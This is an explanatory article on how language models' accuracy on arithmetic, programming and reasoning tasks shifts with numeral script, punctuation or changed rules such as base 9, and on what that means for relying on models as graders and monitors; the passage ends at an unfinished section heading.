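# Language models' uneven competence across surface formats, and what it means for trusting them as graders and monitors

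## One problem in several formats, and models that check other models

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly estimating which words are likely to come next. In this way it can answer a question, write a program or mark another model's answer. How well it does these things often depends on how the problem is written, even when the problem itself stays the same. This matters for checking answers as well as producing them, because developers now use language models to check other models' work and need to know how far to rely on those checks.

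To add 75 and 48 in base 10, the ordinary system, we start with the right-hand column, where 5 + 8 is thirteen. Thirteen is one ten with three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. The left-hand column is 7 + 4 + 1, or twelve, so we write 2 and carry 1. The answer is 123.

In base 9 the procedure is the same, except that a column carries at nine. The right-hand column still adds up to thirteen, which is now one nine and four, so one writes 4 and carries 1. The left-hand column still adds up to twelve, which is one nine and three, so one writes 3 and carries 1. The answer is 134, which converting to decimal confirms. The left digit of a two-digit number in base 9 counts nines, so 75 is 7 × 9 + 5 = 68 and 48 is 4 × 9 + 8 = 44, and 68 + 44 = 112. In base 9, 134 is 1 × 81 + 3 × 9 + 4, which is also 112.

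### Three kinds of change

A problem's surface format is the notation, script, language, wording or layout in which it appears. People use "changing the format" to describe three different kinds of change, and a wrong answer means something different after each.

The change of format that seems mildest is writing the same problem in another notation. In Devanagari digits, which Hindi uses, 75 + 48 = 123 becomes ७५ + ४८ = १२३. Two formats are equivalent when a mechanical conversion turns a correct answer in one into a correct answer in the other, and here the conversion only swaps ten symbols for ten others. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) built a test on this principle by rewriting 336 arithmetic problems in 20 other numeral scripts. Separately, they kept the ordinary digits and varied the punctuation, so that 922,436.38 also appears as 922.436,38, a style common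 in Europe, and as 9,22,436.38, the Indian style.

Since the arithmetic is constant, a model that does worse on the rewritten sums has trouble recognising the digits, keeping track of them during the calculation, or writing out the result, rather than understanding addition. A score on sums alone cannot separate these causes, so Reddy and colleagues also asked models to name the script and to transcribe numbers into ordinary digits without calculating. The format gap is accuracy in the familiar format minus accuracy in the unfamiliar one on matched items. A model that gets 95 of 100 sums right in ordinary digits, and 60 of the same 100 in Devanagari, has a gap of 35 points.

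Changing a rule, by contrast, changes the right answer. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) call a familiar task under unfamiliar conditions a counterfactual task. The same general procedure still solves it. They write a task as a function f that maps an input to an output under conditions w. For addition, w includes the base, so f₁₀(75, 48) = 123 and f₉(75, 48) = 134. The default conditions are the ones behind most written examples of the task. A model that has learned a general procedure for addition should do about as well when the base changes. A sharp drop in accuracy suggests that the model has learned something narrower, tied to base 10.

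Two other explanations need ruling out first. The model may have ignored the instruction and kept working in base 10. To test for this, Wu and colleagues add a comprehension check, an easy question whose answer depends on the new rule. For base 9, they ask for the next whole number after one such as 48, which is 49 in base 10 but 50 in base 9. The new task may also be harder. Wu and colleagues concede that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and that base 11 needs an extra digit symbol.

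Base 9 also shows that a changed rule can be hard to tell from a changed notation. The base-9 sum 75 + 48 is the same problem as 68 + 44 in decimal, so a model could convert both numbers to decimal, add them and convert the result back, reaching 134 without ever carrying at nine. Wu and colleagues class a change of base among those that alter the operation itself, as opposed to superficial changes that a simple substitution undoes. That distinction is less clear for arithmetic, because a correct 134 could reflect either a flexible grasp of carrying or a base-10 skill plus a reliable conversion.

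Other changes of wording or layout should not matter. "Anna has 75 stamps and buys 48 more" can become "Bilal has 75 stamps and buys 48 more", or the two numbers can be stacked one above the other. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) describe such edits as logic-preserving, with examples that include reordering the options in a multiple-choice question and renaming the variables in a program. These edits require no new symbol or rule, so if a model's answer changes, its original success depended partly on something irrelevant. Perhaps the model was trained on the question in its original wording. A changed answer does not show that the model lacks a particular skill. Some edits that seem irrelevant also make the arithmetic longer. Replacing 75 and 48 with 7,583 and 4,896 keeps the story about stamps but doubles the number of columns.

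### Training text, tokens and averages

Models could differ across formats simply because they get more practice in some than in others. Most of what a model can do begins with pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that this text comes mainly from the web, with books and Wikipedia added, and that people in the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of it. Nearly all of them wrote their numbers in base 10, so the model gets far more practice with that format than with other bases. Experiments are needed to determine how far that practice carries over.

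Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, before a model receives it. Most English words become one token each because English makes up so much of the training text. Jurafsky and Martin contrast this with the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, whose 12 words become 27 tokens. Models also differ in how their text is split when it contains numbers. Reddy and colleagues show that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, receives the digits of 922,436.38 as 922, 436 and 38, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro receives each digit separately. So two notations that look equally clear to a person can reach a model as quite different sequences.

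Models often write out step-by-step text, called a chain of thought, before answering. For the base-9 sum, a model might add the right-hand column, note the carry and then move to the left. Users once had to ask for such steps, but developers now train models to write them by default. The steps let a model work through a conversion that it might not manage all at once, and they give another model text to inspect.

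Developers usually measure a model's skill by its accuracy on a benchmark, meaning the share of a fixed set of test questions that it gets right. That share is an average over whatever formats the benchmark contains. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 questions use a familiar format and 50 use an unfamiliar one, and that a model gets 98% of the familiar questions right and 40% of the unfamiliar ones. Its score is 95.1%, and it would be 98% without the unfamiliar questions. A reader couldn't infer the 58-point gap between the formats from either score.

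### Graders, reward models and monitors

People cannot read everything that language models now produce, and ordinary code can check only what someone has specified precisely, so language models do much of the remaining checking.

A grader, or judge, is a model that scores an answer or chooses between answers. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a support assistant handling a refund for a frustrated customer. Code can check whether the refund went through, while a grader judges whether the assistant explained the outcome clearly and showed empathy by comparing the conversation with written criteria. (Anthropic also uses "grader" for code and human reviewers.) The guide describes code as fast and reproducible but brittle when a valid answer arrives in an unexpected form. A program that looks for the string 922,436.38 will reject 922.436,38. Model graders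 are used partly because they can handle free-form text, but Anthropic adds that they need calibration against human graders.

A reward model is a model whose scores help to train another model. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to write better dessert recipes. The reward model scores two recipes for the same cake, and training then makes the assistant more likely to produce text like the higher-scoring recipe. Mistakes do more harm in a reward model than in a grader, where they spoil a measurement. A reward model that scores 134 below 123 on the base-9 sum trains the other model to give the wrong answer.

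A monitor reads another model's inputs, outputs or reasoning and flags what looks harmful or wrong. A shop might use one to check its customer-service chatbot's replies and hold back any that give out another customer's home address.

Recall and the false-alarm rate describe a monitor better than accuracy does. Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose the chatbot sends 1,000 replies, of which 20 reveal an address, and the monitor flags 15 of those 20 along with 49 of the 980 harmless replies. Its recall is 75% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. Its accuracy is 94.6%, which is lower than the 98% that a monitor would score if it never flagged anything.

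Format can affect either number. Jurafsky and Martin mention false alarms in pretraining, where the filters that developers use to remove toxic text often flag harmless writing in African American English. In monitoring, a "positive" is usually a case that the monitor flags as bad, but in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that verify solutions, it is an answer that the verifier accepts as correct. A false positive in that paper is therefore a wrong answer that the verifier accepted, which the operator of a monitor would call a miss.

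### Whether checking needs the same skill as solving

Developers validate a grader by comparing its verdicts with human ones on a sample of cases. The sample tends to look like the text they work with every day: English prose, ordinary digits and popular programming languages. A grader that agrees with people on 95% of that sample may agree with them less often on answers in Tamil digits, in base 9 or in an obscure programming language.

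The main concern is that the solver and grader will make the same mistake. For example, if the problem is 75 + 48 in base 9, a solver that adds in base 10 will answer 123. A grader that also adds in base 10 will accept that wrong answer (a miss) and would reject the correct answer, 134 (a false alarm). A validation sample written entirely in base 10 would not reveal either error.

There is good reason to expect better, because checking is often easier than solving. Filling in a Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a finished grid only means looking for repeats in the rows, columns and boxes. Lu and colleagues note that solving takes exponential time and verifying takes polynomial time, so the difference grows quickly with the size of the puzzle. Some test designers make use of this difference. Anthropic cites BrowseComp, a benchmark for agents that search the web, whose questions are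 hard to solve but easy to verify. If checking were always easier, a weaker grader could supervise a stronger solver. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking advanced mathematics step by step, cautiously expresses this hope.

Many questions, however, offer no shortcut for checking an answer. Someone who does not know the capital of Kazakhstan cannot tell whether "Astana" is right, and Lu and colleagues argue that verifying a factual answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. *S2J* (2025), a paper on reward models, goes further and treats problem-solving ability as the bottleneck on judging ability. On that view, a model grades worse in every format in which it solves problems worse.

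Checking an answer can even be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has many correct answers, a solver needs to find only one, while a checker must be able to tell whether any answer it receives is correct. A checker that can judge single answers can always pick the right option from a list by testing each in turn, but one that can pick from a list may not be able to judge an answer on its own.

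A checker can reject 123 as the answer to the base-9 sum by adding only the right-hand column, which gives 4. But it still has to know that a column carries at nine, and that is the step an unpractised model is most likely to get wrong. A model can check a Sudoku in Devanagari digits just by seeing whether two symbols are the same, without knowing which numbers they stand for. So an easy check should protect a grader from an unfamiliar format only if it skips the step that the format makes hard.

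## Numbers in unfamiliar scripts and notations

In January 2026, Reddy and colleagues reported tests of nine models on arithmetic in unfamiliar numeral scripts. Their analysis focuses on the four large models: Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The five small models did so badly in these scripts that Reddy and colleagues did not analyze those results further.

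Each of the 336 expressions is a sum, difference, product or quotient of numbers with up to eight digits. Reddy and colleagues started with 500 and removed 109 whose numbers were so large that every model failed on them in a trial run. They wrote the operators as words, such as "plus", because they couldn't find standard symbols in many of the scripts. With ordinary digits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same whether the operators were words or symbols.

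### Recognising digits and calculating with them

The table gives each model's average score across the scripts on the two tasks that don't involve arithmetic. The last column gives the model's score at naming one script, Osmanya.

| Model | Naming the script | Copying into ordinary digits | Naming Osmanya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 92% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 89% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 89% | 97% |
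| Llama 3.3 70B | 95% | 77% | 13% |

Several models misidentified Osmanya, a script for Somali, as Osage, the script of an Indigenous language of North America. Reddy and colleagues rule out geographic, linguistic or visual similarity as the reason and suspect a shared blind spot, perhaps from the models' training data. Both English names begin with "Os", which might be enough to confuse a model that has rarely seen either. In this case, agreement between the models would not have been evidence that they were right.

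A model that could not name a script usually could not copy its numbers either (the correlation was 0.70). Reddy and colleagues infer that most copying errors start with a failure to recognise the script. Llama 3.3's results fit this explanation poorly, because it named the Burmese script and Adlam, a script for Fulani, every time but copied none of their numbers correctly.

In the arithmetic itself, average accuracy fell by about 66 to 87% when the digits changed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest. Reddy and colleagues do not specify whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the original score. A model that gets 95% right in ordinary digits would fall to between 8% and 29% if they are percentage points, or between 12% and 32% if they are shares, so the format gap is very large either way.

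Two features of the test make the fall hard to attribute to calculation alone. The prompt told the model to answer in the same script as the question, and a program checked for an exact match. The model therefore had to write the unfamiliar digits as well as read them, while the copying task had tested only reading. The Chinese items also change more than the symbols. In them, 3,826,995 becomes 三百八十二万六千九百九十五, with characters for ten, hundred, thousand and ten thousand, which is closer to spelling a number out than to swapping one set of digits for another.

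### How digits become tokens

Many tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text, so common strings become single tokens. Tokenizers often treat numbers specially. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) contrasts Alibaba's Qwen models, which receive each digit as a separate token, with newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models, which have a token for each number of one, two or three digits.

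A rare symbol may have no token of its own, in which case the model receives the bytes that encode it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, receives the thin space in 922 436,38 as three tokens. A Devanagari digit also takes three bytes in UTF-8, the usual text encoding, so in the worst case a model would receive three tokens for each digit. GPT-4o receives one token for three ordinary digits, so the same number would then take nine times as many tokens in Devanagari. The model would also have to reassemble each digit from its bytes before using it.

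Scripts differ even more in how often their digits appear in training text than in how those digits are tokenized. Reddy and colleagues sampled four large public corpora and found that 72% of the digits were the ordinary 0–9, 9% were Devanagari and 0.1% were Tamil. Scripts whose digits are rare in the corpora are also likely to be tokenized inefficiently, because byte-pair encoding merges frequent sequences. Finding out how much each factor matters requires comparing many scripts, models and prompts at once.

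### Separating the causes with a regression

Reddy and colleagues did this with a mixed-effects logistic regression. It estimates the probability p of a right answer through the odds, p / (1 − p), which are 9 when a model is right 90% of the time and 1 when it is right half the time:

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + b₁ × (digits in the problem) + b₂ × (tokens per digit) + operation + script + prompt + u(model) + v(problem)

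Each script, operation and prompt has its own coefficient, measured against addition in ordinary digits with an English operator. The same sum recurs in many scripts and prompts, so its results are not independent. The "mixed" terms, u and v, give each model and each problem its own starting level, which prevents a strong model or an easy sum from distorting the other estimates.

The coefficient for tokens per digit is −0.198, so each extra token per digit multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 0.82 (e^−0.198). That would lower a model's accuracy from 90% to 88%, or from 50% to 45%. Going from a third of a token per digit to three would multiply the odds by 0.59.

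The script itself lowers accuracy far more than the number of tokens per digit does. With tokens per digit held constant, Devanagari multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.14 and Tamil by 0.03. Inefficient tokenization therefore seems to account for only a small part of the gap, and some other kind of unfamiliarity for most of it. This split is rough because the number of tokens per digit depends largely on the script, so the two effects are hard to separate.

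The regression also covers prompts meant to fix the problem. Naming the script in the prompt did not noticeably help, which makes sense because the models could usually name it already. Putting the operator into a language that uses the script multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.45. The most effective prompt listed the ordinary equivalent of each digit, and its coefficient of 0.581 multiplies the odds by about 1.79. But that prompt was also written entirely in the local language, and translating the whole prompt without the list multiplied the odds by 1.27, so the list itself accounts for a factor of about 1.41.

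The regression estimates imply that a model that is right 95% of the time in ordinary digits would be right 72% of the time in Devanagari, or 82% if the prompt included the mapping. For Tamil, the figures are 39% and 53%. Reddy and colleagues write that explicit mappings can "greatly narrow this gap", and the mapping did bring the largest improvement of any prompt they tried on scripts, but most of the gap remains in these estimates. The regression also assumes that the mapping helps equally in every script, and it omits Gemini along with Adlam, Osmanya, N'Ko, Balinese and Javanese, where accuracy was often zero. It therefore can't show whether a mapping helps more in the rarest scripts.

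### Points, commas and spaces

Accuracy also fell when the digits were ordinary and only the punctuation changed. In a similar regression, the odds of a correct answer with 922.436,38 were 0.10 times those with the American style, 922,436.38. The odds ratio was 0.23 for the French style, 922 436,38, and 0.37 for 922 436.38, which replaces the French decimal comma with a point.

Models do not always do better on the styles that are more common in training text. The French style was the second most common in the corpora, at 10% of the numbers that Reddy and colleagues could classify, yet models did worse on it than on any other except the style of 922.436,38. They suggest that models do badly on that last style because much of the training text with groups of digits separated by points consists of internet addresses, which are not used in arithmetic. Ambiguity may also contribute. In 922.436,38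 + 4.359, only the first number shows that the point separates thousands. Without it, a reader used to American punctuation would take the second number, four thousand three hundred and fifty-nine, for a little over four.

Reddy and colleagues varied which answer formats they accepted, which shows how much of the loss comes from writing the answer. Requiring the question's punctuation, instead of accepting any style, multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.45. Adding a hint that spelled out the separators raised that multiplier to 0.93. They call the hint's effect negligible, which is true relative to accepting any style, but among prompts that required the original punctuation, the hint doubled the odds. Two worked examples raised them about twelvefold, and Reddy and colleagues conclude that much of the failure without examples came from models not knowing how to reproduce the format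 rather than being unable to compute.

### Why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest

Gemini's result is odd because it copied numbers into ordinary digits as accurately as GPT-4o did. Reddy and colleagues note that Gemini, unlike the other three large models, receives numbers as single-digit tokens. They call tokenization an important contributing factor, though not a full explanation. Their results for small models weaken the case for tokenization, because Qwen3 4B also receives single digits, yet its best scores on the punctuation test were the highest of any small model and comparable to those of the large ones.

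Experiments on tokenization also suggest that single-digit tokens are not a handicap in themselves. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained very small models from scratch to add three-digit numbers, varying separately how the models read and wrote numbers. A model that writes 578 as one token has to work out all three digits at once and gets no credit in training for having two of them right, whereas a model that writes single digits can work them out one at a time. The models that wrote single digits learned quickly and reliably, however they read the input. The best runs differed less, and models that read single digits but wrote whole numbers still reached 98.9%. These results don't carry over directly to a model of Gemini's size and training. Baeumel and colleagues also surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found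 that 83 compared models with different number tokens without mentioning the difference.

Reasoning settings are another possible cause. The appendix to the script study gives the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, but no reasoning setting or limit on output length. Reddy and colleagues chose not to try chain-of-thought prompts. Their arithmetic prompts told the models to respond only with the answer, but a model can still do hidden reasoning before it responds. According to Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking*, developers cannot turn this reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains that they have to turn it on in Claude Sonnet 4.5. So Gemini almost certainly reasoned before answering and Claude probably did not, but Gemini still did worse.

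Hidden reasoning can use up a model's token limit before it answers. In *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, a post on Google's developer forum, NeonByteNomad reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro used 65,535 tokens on thinking and returned nothing. Reddy and colleagues count missing answers as a type of error, but for Gemini in the punctuation test they single out answers in the wrong format, which almost disappeared once the prompt contained examples. The cause of Gemini's low score on scripts is still unknown, so it would be rash to treat that score as a measure of how well it can calculate.

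### Comparing 5.7 × 10² with 580

A change of notation can cause errors even when every symbol is familiar. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² (570) and 580. The models were always right when both numbers were in the same notation. With mixed notation and one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, was right 94% of the time. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were right 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

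Yuchi and colleagues then tried to predict the answer from the open models' activations, the numbers that each layer computes for every token. They trained a probe on the activations h at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The probe learns weights w, one for each activation, and a constant c. It predicts that the first number is larger if w · h + c is above zero. They used 8,000 questions with known answers to set the weights and 1,600 new questions to test them, and did not change the language model.

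The probes were right on 93.5% to 98.9% of the new questions. The table compares this with the models' written answers before and after further training.

| Model | Written answer | Probe | Written answer after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a probe term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
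| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

Training the finished models a little further on the same 8,000 questions, which is called fine-tuning, raised the average from 57% to 92%. Yuchi and colleagues also tried a version that rewarded the model both for writing the right answer and for having activations from which a probe could read it. That brought the average to 95%, although Llama 3.1 did slightly worse with it. The test questions came from the same generator as the training questions, with the same prompt and only positive exponents, so the results show improvement only on this kind of question. Yuchi and colleagues did not test whether the fine-tuned models also compare numbers better in scientific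 papers.

### What a probe can and cannot show

In the table, the probe is right 96% of the time and Mistral 7B half the time, but this is weak evidence that the model represented correct answers it didn't output. The probe learned from 8,000 answers, while the model was given one example. When the models had the same 8,000 answers to learn from, most of the difference disappeared.

A linear probe that identifies the larger of two numbers may be doing the comparison itself. Yuchi and colleagues found that a probe can estimate the logarithm of each number from the model's activations. In Mistral 7B, the typical error was 2.3% of the number on their artificial questions and 19% in real scientific papers. Comparing two logarithms takes only a subtraction, which a linear probe can do, so the comparison probe might get the right answer from a model that had stored both sizes but never compared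 them. However, Yuchi and colleagues also found that in four of the seven models, the comparison probe stayed accurate even for numbers so close together that the separate size estimates were too noisy to rank them. This suggests that those models had compared the numbers.

Even then, the probe shows only that the information is present. Later layers may not use it, or the model may compute its answer another way. Testing whether the model uses the information would require altering the relevant activations while it answers and checking whether the answer changes. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their fine-tuning result is consistent with the idea that better internal representations lead to better answers, but the training changed both at the same time.

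A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form the probe cannot read. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models' stored representations of the numbers 0 to 999. In an LSTM, an older type of language model, they found a strong pattern repeating every ten numbers, as expected of a model that registers the last digit. But a linear probe trained to read the last digit did no better than chance, because other variation between the numbers obscured the pattern. The same probe worked well on a transformer, the type of model in general use today, even though its pattern was weaker.

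### Recognising, calculating and stating

Models failed in three different ways in these studies, and each failure needs a different fix. The first is not recognising the symbols. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed this way with Osmanya, as did Llama 3.3 with Adlam, even though Llama could name the script. Asking the model to rewrite a number in ordinary digits reveals this failure, and listing the digit equivalents in the prompt supplies the missing information.

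Most of the script gap probably comes from models failing to calculate with symbols they recognise. All four large models named and copied nine of the scripts perfectly, including Devanagari, Thai and Malayalam. Yet the regression finds a large penalty for all nine, and Malayalam multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.04. A model that can copy the digits could convert the sum to ordinary digits, solve it and convert the answer back, but it has no room for these steps if it must answer immediately. Some of the penalty may come from having to write the answer in the unfamiliar script. Rerunning the test and also accepting answers in ordinary digits would show whether it does.

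Reasoning should help most with this kind of failure, and tests of newer models suggest that it does. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on ordinary numerals in several notations, such as fractions and scientific notation. All three were better at tasks such as comparing and converting numbers than at calculating with them. On unusually long numbers, a high reasoning setting raised Gemini 3's accuracy by 29 percentage points in calculation and by 9 in the other tasks, which had less room to improve. This setting used 21 times as many tokens. Ni did not test other numeral scripts, so it is unknown how large the gap in the script study would be for models of this generation.

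Finally, a model may fail to state something that its activations contain. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes trained on a model's activations could often recover the correct digits of a three-digit calculation, and could also detect whether the model's own answer was wrong. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that one direction in the activations corresponds to whether a mathematical problem has a solution, and a different direction to whether the model will say that it has one.

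One model can have more than one of these failures. With a single example in the prompt, Llama 2 always chose the position, first or second, that held the right answer in the example, regardless of the sizes of the numbers. Using up to five examples, with the right answer in alternating positions, stopped this. But Llama 2 and the other small models still did no better than chance on pairs of numbers within about 7% of each other, while GPT-4.1 was right on 75% to 85% of those pairs.

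## Familiar tasks under changed rules

A model that handles unfamiliar digits may still fail when a rule changes, as one does in base 9. Wu and colleagues ran an early and unusually broad test of whether models can adjust, changing a rule or condition in each of 11 tasks. They compared four models from early 2023: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude 1.3 from Anthropic, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM 2. For nearly every task they used two prompts, one of which added "Let's think step by step".

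### Addition in five bases

The addition test used 1,000 two-digit sums in each base. The table shows GPT-4's scores on this test and on the comprehension check. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the prompt also contained 16 worked sums.

| Base | Without step-by-step prompt | With step-by-step prompt | Comprehension check | With 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 98% | 99.9% |
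| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 90% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 91% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 100% | 88.7% |

The other three models did much worse. Without the step-by-step prompt, all of them scored at least 98.7% in base 10, but their scores in base 9 were 6.6% (GPT-3.5), 2.2% (PaLM 2) and 0.2% (Claude).

For bases other than 10, Wu and colleagues kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so a model that ignored the base would have scored zero. Every base-9 sum therefore involves a carry, while about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 involve none. The extra carries make the base-9 set harder, but they can't explain the gap between GPT-4's scores in the two bases, because GPT-4 got every base-10 sum right, including those with carries.

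The comprehension check asked for the number that follows each of 200 numbers. Half of them ended in the highest digit, as 48 does in base 9, and half ended in 0. Only the first half tests the rule, since 41 follows 40 in all five bases. A model that counted in base 10 when told to use base 9 would therefore score 50%, close to the scores of Claude (47.5%) and PaLM 2 (53.5%). These two models may have failed at base-9 addition only because they did not understand the instruction. GPT-4 scored 90%. Even if all its errors were in the half that requires a carry, it got 80 of those 100 numbers right, and misunderstanding the rule a fifth of the time would not reduce its accuracy on sums from 100% to 23%.

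### Programs, chess and logic

Python counts positions in a list or a piece of text from zero, so position 4 of "qrstu" holds the letter u. Wu and colleagues invented a language called ThonPy, identical to Python except that it counts from one, so position 4 holds t. They gave models programs and asked for the output. On 113 test cases where the two languages give different results, GPT-4's accuracy when prompted to reason step by step fell from 73.5% in Python to 24.8% in ThonPy. It correctly answered 90.9% of the comprehension questions about ThonPy, and most of those questions needed only a simple lookup like the one in "qrstu".

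A programming test showed how an average can hide part of a gap. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, GPT-4's first attempts solved 87.4% in Python and 68.2% in ThonPy. But for most of these problems, the reference solution passes its tests under either language's indexing rule. On the 53 problems where the rule matters, GPT-4's score fell from 82.5% to 40.5%, about twice the overall drop.

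In the chess task, a model had to say whether a sequence of four opening moves was legal. Half of the 400 sequences were legal, so guessing would score 50%. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 scored 87.8% on the normal board and 53.6% when the knights and bishops swapped starting positions. It always correctly said where the swapped pieces started, but evidently knowing this was not enough for it to work out which moves were legal.

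The gap was smaller in logic, where GPT-4 had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Its accuracy with the step-by-step prompt fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense. However, Wu and colleagues chose 81 problems in which GPT-4 classified all the premises as true and its judgement of whether the conclusion was true matched the correct answer. GPT-4 could have scored well on the original versions by judging only whether the conclusion was true, so part of the fall may come from removing that shortcut.

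They found signs of this shortcut in a larger set of 1,204 unaltered logic problems. In a logistic regression, all four models tended to do better when the conclusion's apparent truth matched the right answer and worse when more of the premises seemed false or uncertain, though neither factor affects whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

### How common and how close the new rule is

Without the step-by-step prompt, all four models scored higher in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closest to the default, base 10. Wu and colleagues attribute this to frequency, as bases 8 and 16 are common in computing and so presumably in training text. Base 16 is an especially good test of this explanation because it needs six extra digits, written A to F, and has 256 pairs of digits to add compared with 81 in base 9, yet every model did better on it.

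Two other tasks fit the same pattern. One used compass directions to describe where three objects stood in a room and asked for their coordinates. By default, north pointed towards smaller values of y, as in most image software. GPT-4 placed all three objects correctly in 98% of rooms under this convention and in 71% when north and south were swapped, as in many plotting programs. Its accuracy was between 9% and 24% under the five other arrangements. The other task asked for finger positions for guitar chords. Among the altered tunings, GPT-4 did best on drop D, a popular tuning that lowers the lowest string by a tone.

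Wu and colleagues report that, apart from drop D, accuracy on guitar and ukulele generally fell as the tuning moved further from standard. Their guitar figures support this only loosely. Working step by step, GPT-4 got 12.5% of 120 chords right under the smallest change, which raised the lowest string by a semitone. It got 24.2% right when the next string was raised by two semitones instead. Its lowest score, 10%, did come on the most distant tuning, which altered two strings.

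Frequency is therefore the better supported explanation, but the support is indirect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not published the training data, so nobody could count how often each base appeared in it. The script study counted number styles in public text and found that the more common styles were not always the easier ones. Training otherwise identical models on text with different amounts of base-9 arithmetic would test the effect of frequency directly.

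### Does a gap show that a model memorised the task?

Wu and colleagues infer from the gaps that models rely at least partly on procedures that work only under the default rules. GPT-4 usually scored above chance under the changed rules, so they do not claim that it merely recites, and they describe reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum. Even this moderate conclusion depends on ruling out other causes of the gaps.

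One possible explanation for the lower scores is that the changed task takes more steps. The melody task asked for a particular note of a well-known tune, in its usual key or another. GPT-4, working step by step, was right 64.3% of the time in the usual key and 44.9% in the others. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it. A model that did the same, and transposed 70% of its correctly recalled notes without error, would score 45%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that needing the extra step may itself be a sign of overfitting to the usual key. That is a reasonable description of how the model stores the tune, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a general skill, since transposing is one.

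With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 10 fell from 98.2% on two-digit sums to 83.4% on four-digit sums. In base 9 it fell from 38.6% to 14.6%, and in base 16 from 74.0% to 9.1%. Wu and colleagues interpret the slower decline in base 10 as an effect of memorisation, because extra digits should reduce accuracy only slightly if a model has memorised the answers.

However, GPT-4 cannot have memorised most of its four-digit answers. There are 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers in base 10, few enough to memorise, but 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. An unreliable general procedure would also produce a steep decline. If a model gets each column right with probability p, and errors in different columns are independent, it gets n columns right with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.99, this is 98% for two columns and 96% for four. For p = 0.62, it is 38% and 15%, almost exactly GPT-4's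 scores in base 9. The formula is only a rough guide, since GPT-4's accuracy in the other four bases fell faster than it predicts. But it shows that low scores can fall faster than high ones even when the same kind of procedure produces both.

The worked examples are the best evidence that GPT-4 had a more general skill than its first scores suggested. In base 9, its accuracy rose from 38.6% with no examples to 48.1% with one, 67.0% with two, 79.7% with four, 85.8% with eight and 88.4% with 16. In base 8, one example raised its accuracy from 60.2% to 97.3%. The examples did not change the model, and even 16 of them could not supply the answers to a thousand other sums. They showed GPT-4 how to set out the working, which it could then apply to new numbers most of the time.

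Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16, and that the gains from adding examples were levelling off. The levelling off is clearest in base 9, where going from eight examples to 16 added 2.6 points, compared with 7.3 in base 11. But a single example cut accuracy from 56.5% to 25.7% in base 11 and from 74.0% to 49.1% in base 16, perhaps because only these two bases use letters as digits.

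It would also help to compare the models with people, but Wu and colleagues did not test any. They hypothesise that people would do as well under the new rules if they had enough time, though perhaps not with a time limit, and they concede that their tests may not have given the models enough room to work. Someone adding in base 9 for the first time will be slow and make slips, but few observers would conclude that this person had only memorised sums in base 10. The kind of error would distinguish memorisation from lack of practice. A model that falls back on base 10 answers 123 to 75 + 48, while a model that carries at nine but makes slips gives a variety of wrong answers.

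### Predicting one score from the other

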